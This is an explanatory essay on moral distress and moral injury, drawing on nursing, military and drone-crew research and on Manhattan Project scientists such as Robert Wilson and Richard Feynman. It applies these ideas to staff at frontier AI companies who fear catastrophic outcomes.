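# How moral distress among builders of dangerous technology shapes their decisions

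## What moral distress is, and which builders left records of it

Moral distress is the strain people feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but something prevents them, or seems to prevent them, from doing it. The idea comes from nursing, but it also fits some of the scientists and engineers who built technologies they thought might kill very large numbers of people. The best-documented are the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs. The most recent are staff at the companies that train the most capable AI models. Both groups are builders, meaning people whose own work advances the technology, as distinct from its users, victims and regulators. A builder who comes to fear the work can object to it, leave it, find reasons to carry on, or work faster because a rival might get there first.

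### Distress, residue and injury

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. By his definition, which Brown and Solbakk quote in *Moral distress* (2026), a nurse suffers it when she knows what she ought to do but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" for her to act. Jameton distinguished this from moral uncertainty, where a person cannot tell which values apply, and from a moral dilemma, where two clear principles conflict.

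Epstein and Delgado use two nursing-home cases in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress* to distinguish moral distress from a moral dilemma. Mr Anderson, who is 92 and has advanced Alzheimer's disease, can no longer swallow properly. His family wants a feeding tube, and the staff favour comfort care. This is a dilemma because a reasonable person could defend either choice. Mr Jones, who is 82 and has dementia, has put three members of staff in the emergency room. His nurses are sure that he needs a moderate dose of sedative, but the doctors who would have to prescribe it see him only briefly, and his wife refuses. The nurses are in moral distress because they know what they would do but can't do it.

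Researchers have argued since then about how much of Jameton's definition to keep. Of the 58 papers that Brown and Solbakk sorted, 25 tie moral distress to institutional constraints, 19 also include constraints inside the person, such as a lack of courage, and 14 define it more broadly still. One of those 14, *A Broader Understanding of Moral Distress* (Campbell, Ulrich and Grady, 2016), describes six types of distress that the traditional definition leaves out. Brown and Solbakk think this goes too far, because the distinctive feature of moral distress is the conflict between an "I must" and an "I can't". They do loosen Jameton's definition in one respect, replacing his *knowing* the right thing with what a person *takes* to be right, since a false belief feels the same as a true one. So a physicist can be in real moral distress about a bomb and still be mistaken about it, and the distress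 is evidence only of the physicist's conviction.

Moral distress may outlast its cause. *Moral distress – a threat to dementia care?* recounts that Jameton later divided it into initial distress, which is frustration and anger at the obstacle, and reactive distress, which people feel when they have not acted on their initial distress. Researchers now use the term "moral residue" for distress that remains after an episode ends and makes the next one worse. Epstein and Delgado give the hypothetical example of Mr Jones, who has a stroke and goes to hospital. His nurses' distress falls sharply but not to zero, because they remember that nobody listened. When the next such patient arrives, their distress starts at a higher level.

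Moral injury is more severe than moral distress. It is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent, or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston, developed the idea in his 1994 book *Achilles in Vietnam*. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) requires a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, by Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), shifted the focus from the leader's betrayal to the person's own part in events. Shay gives an example of the kind of case they describe. A Marine sniper at Fallujah found the enemy sniper who had been hitting his unit, and saw through the scope that the man had a baby strapped to his chest. Believing that the rules of engagement allowed the shot and that his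 duty required it, the Marine fired and saw the round land.

One person can experience both versions, as when a Marine obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind. A builder might also experience both, feeling betrayed by the officials who used a weapon and guilty for having made it.

The relationship between moral distress and moral injury is still unsettled. VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, put them on one spectrum and define moral injury as moral distress that persists. A drawback of their scheme is that its definition of distress omits the constraint, which is the part an employer can change. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened a category in its diagnostic manual to read "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", a change that the Human Flourishing Program (2025) at Harvard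 had worked for. The category is not a diagnosis, as Smith (2026) points out in *Defining Moral Injury*, and moral injury still has no agreed definition.

### What moral distress is not

A person can be afraid without making a moral judgement. A physicist in 1942 who lies awake thinking about a German bomb is afraid, but she is morally distressed only if she also thinks she ought to be doing something and can't.

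Guilt is about a particular act. An engineer who regrets skipping a safety test feels guilty, even though nobody stopped him from running it. Litz and colleagues distinguish guilt from shame, in which a person condemns their whole self. Guilt tends to lead people to make amends, while shame leads them to withdraw and hide. If that holds for scientists as well as soldiers, builders who feel guilt should be the ones who sign petitions, while those who feel shame stay quiet and leave few records.

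Burnout is exhaustion, and a programmer can burn out from working eighty-hour weeks on something she is proud of. Moral distress may lead to burnout, which Epstein and Delgado list among its possible consequences, so the two often occur together. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 study of people who work on AI, describes a mixture of them. Several practitioners spoke of what the study calls "ethical fatigue", the strain of keeping up a moral commitment in workplaces that undervalue it or only pretend to share it.

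Post-traumatic stress disorder typically follows a threat to life, as when a technician who survived a laboratory explosion now jumps at a slammed door. Moral injury shares some of its symptoms, but researchers disagree about which ones. In the studies that Litz and colleagues reviewed, veterans who had been exposed to atrocities tended to relive them and to avoid reminders, but the exposure did not seem to cause the constant bodily alertness that follows mortal danger. Shay disagrees about the kind of moral injury he describes, in which a leader betrays his people. He reports that the body reacts to the betrayal as if to a physical attack, and that the effect lasts.

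### Why builders are an unusual case

Moral distress also occurs outside hospitals. David Resnik applied the idea to scientists in *Moral Distress in Scientific Research* (2016), a reply to Campbell, Ulrich and Grady, after Jameton had encouraged him to write on the subject. Evidence has accumulated slowly since then. *Investigating Moral Distress in Clinical Research Professionals* reports interviews with ten people who run medical trials, who described commercial pressure, worry for participants, compromised science and hierarchy. In *Who Speaks for Ethics* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, 30 of 121 respondents said they "rarely" or "never" felt able to intervene on an ethical issue. So the conditions for moral distress, a concern and an obstacle to acting on it, are common enough in technical work. But neither study looked specifically at people who thought their own product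 might cause mass death.

A builder who does think so differs from Mr Jones's nurses in three ways. First, the possible harm is enormous, which makes almost any sacrifice look proportionate but also makes any one person's contribution look trivial. Second, the harm is uncertain. A nurse usually finds out whether she was right about a sedative, but a physicist who thinks a weapon will start an arms race may wait decades to learn, and if no catastrophe comes she may never know whether she was wrong or the world was lucky. Third, the harm lies mostly in the future. Moral injury is an awkward fit before the event, because Litz and colleagues' model starts from an act that has severely and abruptly broken a person's moral expectations. Learning about such an act also counts, so the news from Hiroshima could have morally injured a physicist in Chicago, while an AI researcher who dreads a catastrophe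 that has not happened has, at most, distress.

A builder who refuses to do harmful work also knows that somebody else will do it. *On Genies and Bottles* (Koepsell, 2009) challenges an old maxim that blames technologists and politicians, but not scientists, for deadly technologies. Even a builder who rejects that maxim has the practical problem that refusing does not prevent the harm. The nurses could solve their problem with one prescription, but a physicist who stops work has not stopped the bomb. When she says "I can't", the obstacles include colleagues who will carry on and perhaps a foreign programme that no manager at home controls.

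Many builders were too unsure of the right course for Jameton's definition to apply. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, notes evidence that several participants and potential participants in the Manhattan Project were ambivalent about whether they should take part. They saw good reasons both to seek the knowledge and to leave it alone. Strictly, this is a moral dilemma rather than moral distress. A person may move from one to the other within months, as they become more certain or as the reasons for continuing disappear.

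### Four things a worried builder can do

The standard vocabulary for discontent inside organisations comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving the organisation or the work, silently or with a public statement. Voice means trying to change what the organisation does by objecting, internally or in public. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman presents these as the two main active responses to discontent, for customers as well as members. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so, Hirschman thought, readier to speak up. Voice is often the harder choice because it tends to take more effort and cause more stress, as Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* observes. Exit and voice are not mutually exclusive, as Hirschman (2008) states in *Exit and voice*, and a resignation letter published in a newspaper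 is both.

Most worried builders, though, neither leave nor object, and Hirschman's pair says little about what goes on in their heads. Two further responses fill the gap, which makes four:

- **Advocacy** is voice, from a word with a supervisor to a public campaign.
- **Exit** is departure, with or without an explanation.
- **Rationalization** is the adoption of a justification because it relieves discomfort, when the evidence does not support it. The psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the wider family of such habits is moral disengagement.
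- **Acceleration** is continuing or speeding up the work, here especially out of fear of a rival or of some worse outcome.

A builder may have good reasons to stay, so staying is not in itself rationalization. Research on veterans shows why good reasons and rationalization are hard to tell apart. In Litz and colleagues' model, a soldier recovers partly by coming to see what he did as the product of extreme circumstances at one moment, not of a rotten character. A builder who is still doing the work could explain it in the same words as a veteran whose war is over, but for the builder the explanation may only make it easier to continue.

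The nursing research only partly overlaps with this list. Epstein and Delgado write that clinicians with accumulated distress may become morally numb, object on grounds of conscience, or burn out, and that some consider quitting. They describe nothing like acceleration. Nurses are not racing a rival hospital to develop a dangerous treatment, so evidence about that response has to come from the builders.

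One person may pass through several of the four. The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American bomb effort in 1939 because he feared a German one. By the spring of 1945 he was trying to reach the president to warn him about the consequences of using the bomb.

### The bomb project and the AI companies

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to a bomb. The US Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, achieved the first controlled chain reaction that December. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State produced the uranium and plutonium, and the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under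 J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the bombs. The scientists did not decide what to do with them. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) assigns an important role to the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators chaired by Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and advised by four senior scientists. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and historians believe that President Truman made the decision later that day. The Franck Report, in which a Met Lab group argued against a surprise attack, is dated 11 June. Los Alamos tested a bomb on 16 July, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

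A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Examples are OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; Google DeepMind; and Meta. They train models in very large data centres, sell access to the models as chatbots and programming tools, and compete for customers, investors and staff. Executives and boards decide what to train and when to release it. Leaders as well as junior employees have expressed concern about mass death. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

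The comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI companies has limits. The Manhattan Project was a wartime state programme, and its product was meant to kill. AI companies sell things that people find useful, and the feared catastrophe would be an accident, a misuse or a loss of control. Secrecy also worked differently. The Army ordered the younger Met Lab scientists to meet only in twos and threes, and one of them, John Simpson, did not know that his seniors were discussing the same worries. An AI researcher works under confidentiality agreements, but she can read outsiders' tests of her employer's product and can take a job with a competitor. Unlike any Los Alamos physicist, she may also own shares in the company, so that her savings depend on the work that troubles her.

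### How far to trust the records

Much of what people say about the physicists' state of mind comes from accounts the physicists gave long afterwards. Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos in his twenties, told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. Simpson, writing in 1981, remembered that the wartime scientists and engineers "recognized early" what nuclear energy would mean and grappled with the question from 1944. Part of the difference is real, since Byers finds that by 1944 the pace in Chicago had slackened while Los Alamos was still racing to finish. The men's later views may also explain part of it. Feynman was looking back with some regret, and Simpson had helped to lead the scientists' political movement after the war, which gave him a reason to remember its beginnings as early and widely shared.

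Documents from the time are better evidence than memoirs, though they also reflect their writers' views. On 27 March 1945 Groves wrote a note of a conversation in which the undersecretary of war had asked him whether anyone was flinching from the use of the bomb. Groves said that he had heard no rumours of it, and added that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. Few people would volunteer that motive in a memoir. The note is nearly worthless as a survey of opinion, because it shows only that no doubts had reached Groves, or none that he cared to pass on.

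The surviving accounts are also unrepresentative. Well over 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and very few of them published recollections. Those who did were mostly eminent, remorseful, or both. A chemist who did her job, felt little about it and went home in 1946 hardly appears in the record. An estimate based on the memoirs would therefore exaggerate how common distress was.

The public resignation statement is today's equivalent of the memoir. Its great advantage is that its author writes within days of the choice, before anyone knows how things will turn out. But people write such statements to persuade legislators, former colleagues, the press or a future employer, and they select their reasons to suit. Though it may be sincere, the statement is good evidence of what the writer wanted readers to think and weaker evidence of what led to the decision, which might have been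 a quarrel, a better offer or tiredness. Colleagues who had the same worries but stayed, or who left silently, have published nothing to compare it with. What a person gave up, whether a salary, unvested shares or a security clearance, is harder to misrepresent than the reasons for leaving.

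## What studies of nurses and soldiers show about distress and later choices

Memoirs and resignation letters come only from people who chose to write them. Researchers who study nurses and soldiers can partly avoid this problem by giving the same questionnaire to everyone in a hospital or military unit, including people who would never write publicly about their consciences. The answers show fairly clearly which problems accompany moral distress, but they provide much less evidence about what distressed people do later.

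### How a questionnaire scores moral distress

The Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP) is one current clinical questionnaire, based on a 32-item scale that Corley and colleagues wrote for intensive-care nurses in 2001. *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version* describes how later researchers shortened that scale and adapted it for other professions. They then added items on teams and the wider system, because the shorter version covered only clinical causes of distress.

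The MMD-HP has 27 statements, each describing a situation that might cause moral distress. Respondents rate each one twice from 0 to 4, once for how often it happens and once for how distressing it is. One statement is about patient care that suffers from a lack of resources, equipment or beds. A nurse who rates it 3 for frequency and 4 for distress scores 3 × 4 = 12 on that statement, out of a possible 16. Adding the scores for all 27 statements gives a total between 0 and 432. Eight of the statements concern the system, six the patient and thirteen the team, according to *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians*.

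For comparison, American military surgeons who had deployed to Afghanistan and Iraq averaged 104 in *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons*, with individual totals from 37 to 179. Their median score on the item about resources was 6. It is hard to say whether 104 is high. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* points out that nobody has set a benchmark for a high or low total, so a score can only be interpreted by comparing it with other people's scores.

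Multiplying the frequency rating by the distress rating can give very different experiences the same score. A surgeon who is deeply distressed by a rare event scores 4 on that item (1 × 4), and so does a colleague who is mildly bothered by the same thing every day (4 × 1). A nurse who constantly sees bad care but no longer feels anything about it scores 0 (4 × 0), the same as a nurse who never sees it.

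### How a questionnaire scores moral injury

Respondents to the Moral Injury Events Scale, which William Nash and colleagues published in 2013 for use with military personnel, rate their agreement with each of nine statements from 1 to 6. Two statements concern wrongs that other people committed, four concern the respondent's own acts and failures to act, and three concern betrayal by leaders, fellow service members and people outside the military. A soldier who thinks that he behaved well but that his commander lied to him might give the betrayal statements 6, 5 and 1, for an average of 4, and all four statements about his own conduct 1. A single total would hide the difference between him and a soldier who trusts his commander but is ashamed of himself, so researchers usually report the three parts separately.

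The two soldiers are likely to suffer differently. Walker, O'Donnell and Litz (2024) associate shame, self-blame and poor self-worth with a person's own transgressions, and anger and loss of trust with being subjected to someone else's. A person's own transgressions may also do more damage. *The Association of Moral Injury and Healthcare Clinicians' Wellbeing*, a review, describes a 2021 study in which Dale and colleagues followed 265 American health workers. Over time, the workers' own transgressions affected burnout more than other people's did. Both kinds were associated with depression, but only the workers' own were associated with anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

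A weakness of the Events Scale is that it mixes events with reactions. One statement is about whether respondents acted against their own values, and the next is about whether this troubles them. Mattson, Peteet and Maguen (2026) advise clinicians to measure both the event and the symptoms it causes. The newer Moral Injury Outcome Scale focuses on the symptoms, as *Acceptance and commitment therapy for moral injury* explains. But researchers have not agreed on how severe the symptoms must be to count as a case, and Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how common moral injury is.

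People who have never been in combat can also score highly. In *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), members of the armed forces averaged 2.66 on the statements about other people's wrongs, compared with 3.16 across all occupations. Educators and first responders scored significantly higher than members of the armed forces.

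### Exhaustion, depression and suicidal thoughts

The best-supported finding about moral distress is that people who feel more of it tend to be more emotionally exhausted. *Moral Distress and Emotional Exhaustion in Healthcare Professionals* (Orgambídez, Borrego and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 studies of about 2,400 people, mostly nurses, and found a correlation of 0.33.

A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. Squaring 0.33 gives 0.11, so differences in moral distress account for about 11 per cent of the differences in exhaustion. If a hospital split its staff into two halves by moral distress, and both measures followed a bell curve, about 61 in 100 of the more distressed half would be more exhausted than the typical colleague, against 39 in 100 of the other half. A manager could not use that difference to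 pick out who will burn out, but across thousands of staff it adds up to many tired people. The correlation also varies from place to place, and Orgambídez and colleagues expect a new study to find one between 0.13 and 0.50.

Correlations for moral injury are about as large. *Moral injury and mental health among health-care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) pooled 33 studies from 13 countries, with 31,849 participants. Moral injury correlated with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, burnout and suicidal thoughts, with coefficients between 0.30 and 0.41. The link with depression and anxiety was weaker in samples where more people cared directly for COVID patients.

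The findings on suicide are more alarming and less precise. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* reports a survey of 1,232 American veterans, health workers and first responders. About 6 per cent of them, or roughly 74 people, screened positive for probable moral injury. After adjustment for other mental health problems, their odds of having had suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks were 3.4 times those of the others. In a group where 11 in 100 people have such thoughts, multiplying the odds by 3.4 would raise the figure to about 29 or 30 in 100. The odds of ever having attempted suicide were 6.2 times as high, but some of those attempts may have come years before the event that caused the injury. Because so few people screened positive, the true ratio for attempts could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 13.4. All 12 military studies in a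 review, *Examining the Association Between Moral Injury and Suicidal Behavior in Military Populations*, also found a link, although the reviewers rated only two of them as high quality.

Almost all of this research is cross-sectional. It measures each person once, so it can't show whether distress or exhaustion came first. Distress may wear nurses out, but worn-out nurses may also notice more wrong around them, and a badly run ward could cause both. Only one of the 14 studies in the exhaustion meta-analysis followed the same people over time.

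### Wanting to leave and leaving

For this subject, whether distress makes people quit matters more than whether it makes them tired, but the evidence on quitting is weaker. In *Does moral distress in emergency department nurses contribute to intentions to leave*, Boulton and Farquharson (2023) tried to pool the research on emergency nurses, but the five usable studies they found were too different to combine. They would have preferred records linking each nurse's distress to whether that nurse actually left, but doubted that any existed because hospitals usually report departures by department.

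Individual studies do find a link between distress and wanting to leave. In *Moral Distress and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia*, 160 nurses filled in the MMD-HP and a questionnaire about quitting, and the correlation between the two was again 0.33. Distress and five other factors, such as experience and department, together explained 15 per cent of the variation in how much the nurses wanted to leave.

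Burnout may not be the only reason distressed nurses want to leave. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.32 between moral distress and burnout, and of 0.48 between burnout and wanting to leave. If distress made nurses want to leave only by burning them out, distress and wanting to leave should correlate at about 0.32 × 0.48, or 0.15. The Saudi figure is twice that. The comparison is rough because the samples come from different countries, but it suggests that some nurses want to leave because of the moral problem itself.

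Mild distress may not affect later choices. *A national study of moral distress among U.S. internal medicine physicians* found that, during the pandemic, physicians with low or moderate moral distress were not clearly more likely to intend to leave patient care than those with none. For those with high distress, the odds were at least three times as high.

Studies also set a low threshold for intending to leave. *Ethical decision-making climate, moral distress, and intention to leave among ICU professionals* measured it by agreement with the statement "I have thoughts about leaving my current position/job." Many people who have such thoughts stay in their jobs for years.

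The Brazilian study *Adaptation and validation of the Brazilian version* surveyed 322 health professionals on whether they had ever left a clinical post, or considered leaving one, because of moral distress.

| Answer | People | Average MMD-HP score |
|---|---|---|
| Never left or considered it | 106 | 66 |
| Considered leaving but stayed | 136 | 120 |
| Left a post | 80 | 127 |

Of the 216 people who had at least thought about leaving, 80 (37 per cent) had left. Distress was clearly different between people who had thought about leaving and people who hadn't, but the scores of those who left and those who stayed differed by only seven points on a scale that runs to 432. Other factors, perhaps money, family or another job offer, must largely determine who leaves.

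The Brazilian figures have two weaknesses. Respondents were asked about leaving because of moral distress, so the wording partly assumes the link it is supposed to test. Distress was also measured at the time of the survey, and some of the 80 may have left their posts years earlier.

### How distress builds up

Mr Jones's nurses carried moral residue from one patient to the next. In 2009, Elizabeth Epstein, who co-wrote that case, and Ann Hamric proposed that this residue makes distress increase over repeated episodes. They called this the crescendo effect.

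Suppose each bad case adds 6 points to a nurse's distress on a 10-point scale, and 5 of those points fade before the next case. If she starts at 0, she will be at 5 after five cases. A minor dispute that adds only 3 points then takes her to 8, higher than the 6 she reached in her first case. She may then resign over something that looks trivial to a new colleague.

The account is plausible but hard to test with a single survey. It predicts that long-serving staff will react more strongly than newcomers to the same event. But if the most distressed people quit, the long-serving staff who remain will be the ones who coped, and a survey could miss the effect. Following people for years would give better evidence. Zerach, Levinstein and Levi-Belz (2024) followed combat veterans over time and found that betrayal during service predicted later suicidal thoughts through depression and loneliness.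 This supports the idea that harm outlasts its cause, though it does not show harm rising step by step. The Brazilians who had left a post still had the highest average score of the three groups, which is consistent with residue carrying over to the next job. But they may simply be people who feel distress more strongly wherever they work.

Accumulated distress could also lead to numbness, withdrawal from patients or conscientious objection. Evidence for these outcomes comes mostly from case descriptions and interviews, partly because of the limits of the questionnaires. Numbness lowers the MMD-HP score, as explained above, so a ward whose staff have stopped caring could look healthy. Numbness might also help explain why emergency nurses in Boulton and Farquharson's review reported only low to moderate distress, even though in one study as many as 51 per cent had left or considered leaving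 because of it. The reviewers' own explanation is that the scales leave out what troubles emergency nurses, such as caring for patients in corridors.

Withdrawal from patients is easier to measure because standard burnout questionnaires cover cynicism and detachment as well as exhaustion. But Orgambídez and colleagues pooled only the exhaustion scores.

Objection is the least visible of the three. *Psychometric testing of the Swedish version of the measure of moral distress* describes two extra questions at the end of the MMD-HP, both about leaving, which Hirschman called exit. The scale has no question about objecting, which he called voice. If a nurse refused to take part in a treatment, argued with the consultant and kept her job, her answers would not show that she had objected.

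### Drone crews and distance

Builders work far from the people their technology may harm. Drone crews seem like a natural test of whether that distance protects people from moral injury, because they can kill someone on another continent and go home for dinner, and they face almost no physical danger.

In a 2013 study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They looked at diagnoses and counselling for mental health problems between 2003 and 2011. The raw rate was higher among the drone pilots, at 25.0 per 1,000 person-years against 15.9. After adjustment for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems, the two groups did not differ significantly. Distance from the battlefield therefore did not seem to have either protected the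 drone pilots or made them worse off.

In a study published in 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators. About 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the 10 to 18 per cent they cite for troops returning from deployment, but well above the rate of less than 1 per cent in drone operators' medical records. The gap between the survey and the records suggests that studies based on records, including Otto and Webber's, miss many cases.

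Neither study measured moral injury. A low rate of post-traumatic stress is unsurprising among crews who work from a trailer in Nevada, and it doesn't show how many of them feel guilty or betrayed. The crews are physically far from their targets, but they may watch a man for days on a screen, see him with his children, and then see what the missile did. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, argues that the design of such displays affects what operators can notice and care about. On that view, the important factor is how much of the harm a person sees, and a drone operator sees far more than a physicist or a programmer does.

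### What psychiatry now recognises

*The Importance of Recognizing Moral Trauma in Clinical Care* (VanderWeele and Wortham, 2025) reports that in December 2024 the American Psychiatric Association approved adding moral problems to a category in its manual, DSM-5-TR, that had covered only religious and spiritual ones. The category is now called "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". Its new text, as quoted in the paper, covers "experiences that disrupt one's understanding of right and wrong", or that disrupt a person's sense that they themselves, other people or institutions are good.

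The category is in the section "Other Conditions That May Be a Focus of Clinical Attention", which is for problems that are not mental disorders. A psychiatrist can now record a patient's moral problem, with or without a diagnosis such as depression. It is therefore an overstatement to say that moral injury has been "officially recognized as mental health condition", as a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health news headline did. The category is also very broad. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025), in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem*, include moral dilemmas and moral distress in it as well as moral injury.

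Critics worry about how clinicians will use the category. *Moral orienting systems* warns that a diagnostic manual encourages people to treat an organisation's failures as a problem inside the person they upset. The clinicians who favour the category share part of this concern. Mattson, Peteet and Maguen write that guilt or anger may come from an accurate moral judgement, and that a therapist who corrects it too quickly may invalidate the patient's experience. An engineer who can't sleep because her employer skipped a safety test may need the employer to run the test.

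### What carries over to builders

The distinction between one's own acts and betrayal by leaders should apply well to builders. If Dale and colleagues' result holds outside hospitals, a weapon scientist's own work should trouble him more than what officials did with it. The finding that most people who think of leaving stay probably applies to builders too, since they often have more to lose by quitting than nurses, who can usually find similar work at another hospital. A builder's distress is therefore poor evidence that he is about to resign, and a lab that uses resignations to measure distress among its staff will miss most of it.

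The effects should not be expected to be the same size among builders. The MMD-HP's items cover patients, beds and clinical teams, so a version for a weapons laboratory or an AI company would need new items and new testing. Its scoring would also suit builders badly, because a physicist may face only one troubling decision in her career, while a nurse may face the same kind of wrong every week. On this scale, the worst such one-time decision would add 4 points out of 432.

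The greater difference is that nurses and soldiers usually know what they did or saw, while a builder may fear a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Mattson, Peteet and Maguen advise tying symptoms to an event, which works for nurses and soldiers but not for this builder. Because her distress depends on a forecast, a rumour about a rival's progress or a colleague's reassurance can change it even when the danger stays the same.

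## When builders become distressed, and when they do not

If distress depends on a forecast, two people who face the same danger can feel very differently about it. The Manhattan Project allows a rough test of why. In the spring of 1945, scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago and at Los Alamos were working towards the same weapon, expected it to succeed and knew that Germany was close to defeat. Many in Chicago were arguing about what the bomb would do to the world, while few at Los Alamos asked whether they should go on.

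### Two laboratories in the spring of 1945

The fear that had started the project was fading at both the Illinois and New Mexico sites. According to Byers, the war turned in the Allies' favour in 1943, and many of the scientists began to worry less about a German bomb than about a postwar arms race. They also knew that Japan lacked the resources to make atomic bombs. By early 1945, anyone at either site who had joined only to beat Hitler to the weapon had a reason to reconsider.

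The Met Lab had largely solved its main problems, so its scientists had time to discuss nuclear energy in the post-war world. They considered whether to forgo even a test of the bomb, and later whether to demonstrate it somewhere uninhabited. These discussions led to the Franck Report in June and a poll of the laboratory's scientists in July.

The work at Los Alamos was far from finished. In 1944 the laboratory's physicists had discovered that their plutonium had a high rate of spontaneous fission, in which atoms split unprompted and release neutrons. Because of these neutrons, a simple bomb that fired one piece of plutonium at another would have blown itself apart too early, so the laboratory reorganised to develop one that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium. Robert Wilson ran the research division, which had about 40 physicists. In March 1945, as Wilson recalled in *A Reluctant Division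 Leader*, they also took on the job of measuring the first test explosion. They had three or four months to plan the experiments, build the equipment and install it in the desert.

### Wilson's meeting

Wilson was about 30 and had been a pacifist before the war. In *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, a 1982 conversation with the historian of science Owen Gingerich presented by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalled asking Oppenheimer awkward questions from the start, such as why the Russians had no part in the project. Oppenheimer seemed uncomfortable and would soon change the subject to something practical.

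Early in 1945 Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the impact of the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that Army security officers would make trouble for him. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About 20 people attended and asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and that if they didn't know about the bomb, they would design a peace that didn't account for it. The physicists distrusted the Army and expected it to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. They also thought others could build whatever Los Alamos could. So they agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it, if only so that the delegates would know what they were dealing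 with.

This was a serious argument, but it supported a demonstration, not an attack on a city. The conference opened on 25 April, and the argument no longer applied once the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before Los Alamos had a bomb to test. Wilson later called the group's conclusion a rationalization, although he may have meant only a rationale.

Word and Silence (2019), a blog that collects the scientists' remarks from those months, quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè as saying "We have been too late" when he heard that Hitler was dead. Wilson had thought of himself as fighting the Nazis, not particularly the Japanese. He later said he would like to think that when Germany surrendered he would have stopped, taken stock and walked away. But he said that leaving "simply was not in the air", although Joseph Rotblat had left a few months before.

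Richard Feynman, whom Wilson had recruited at Princeton, was harder on himself for forgetting why he had joined. He told the BBC that he joined because of the danger from Germany, and that once he had started, he kept trying to make the project succeed. When Germany fell, it did not occur to him that his reason for being there had gone. He came to think it was immoral not to have reconsidered.

Both men kept working after Germany surrendered. Feynman never reconsidered whether he should. Wilson had reconsidered early and found a new reason to continue that did not depend on Germany, which may be why the surrender did not make him reconsider again. Both were speaking more than 35 years later, and may have remembered themselves as more thoughtless than they were.

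### Why Los Alamos was quieter

The simplest explanation is that people at Los Alamos were too busy. An incident in Wilson's memoir shows how this could happen. A physicist from another division came to the cyclotron to stack small cubes of enriched uranium hydride, bringing them close to a self-sustaining chain reaction. Wilson, standing beside him, wondered why the neutron counter was silent and found that its power supply was off. When it was switched on, the counter "started blazing away". A few more cubes might have killed them. Wilson complained to the physicist, then the man's group leader, the division leader, and finally Oppenheimer. But everyone was "hysterically busy", and Wilson was due at the test site the next day, so he went. He came to believe that if he had stayed to press the matter, he might have saved two people who died later, and the incident remained on his conscience.

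Wilson noticed the danger and got angry about it, but the deadline kept him from following it up. If the same thing happened with larger worries about the bomb, there may have been a good deal of distress at Los Alamos that nobody had time to act on.

Busy people may also be enjoying themselves. Wilson had refused to lead the division until Enrico Fermi promised to meet him every week to discuss the physics. He wrote that he was ready to sell his soul for the chance, and that apart from one argument the meetings were "pure pleasure". Absorption, unlike overwork, doesn't need a deadline. An absorbed scientist may spend a free evening on the physics, when one who was only overworked might start to worry. Feynman's account fits absorption better, because he did not remember having any doubts to put aside.

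Secrecy explains less than one might expect. The Army ordered scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger ones held seminars anyway. Although Los Alamos was remote, its scientists tried to be open with one another, and Wilson travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier of technical news. Nobody had forbidden him to mention the arguments about a demonstration as well, and he did so in both places. Even so, he did not know that the Chicago group had sent the government a formal proposal.

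Dividing the work into small pieces probably spared most of the project's employees distress, since a plant worker at Oak Ridge who did not know she was helping to make a bomb could hardly object to it. But this cannot explain the silence of the senior physicists at Los Alamos. Wilson, for one, always felt he knew too much about what was going on there.

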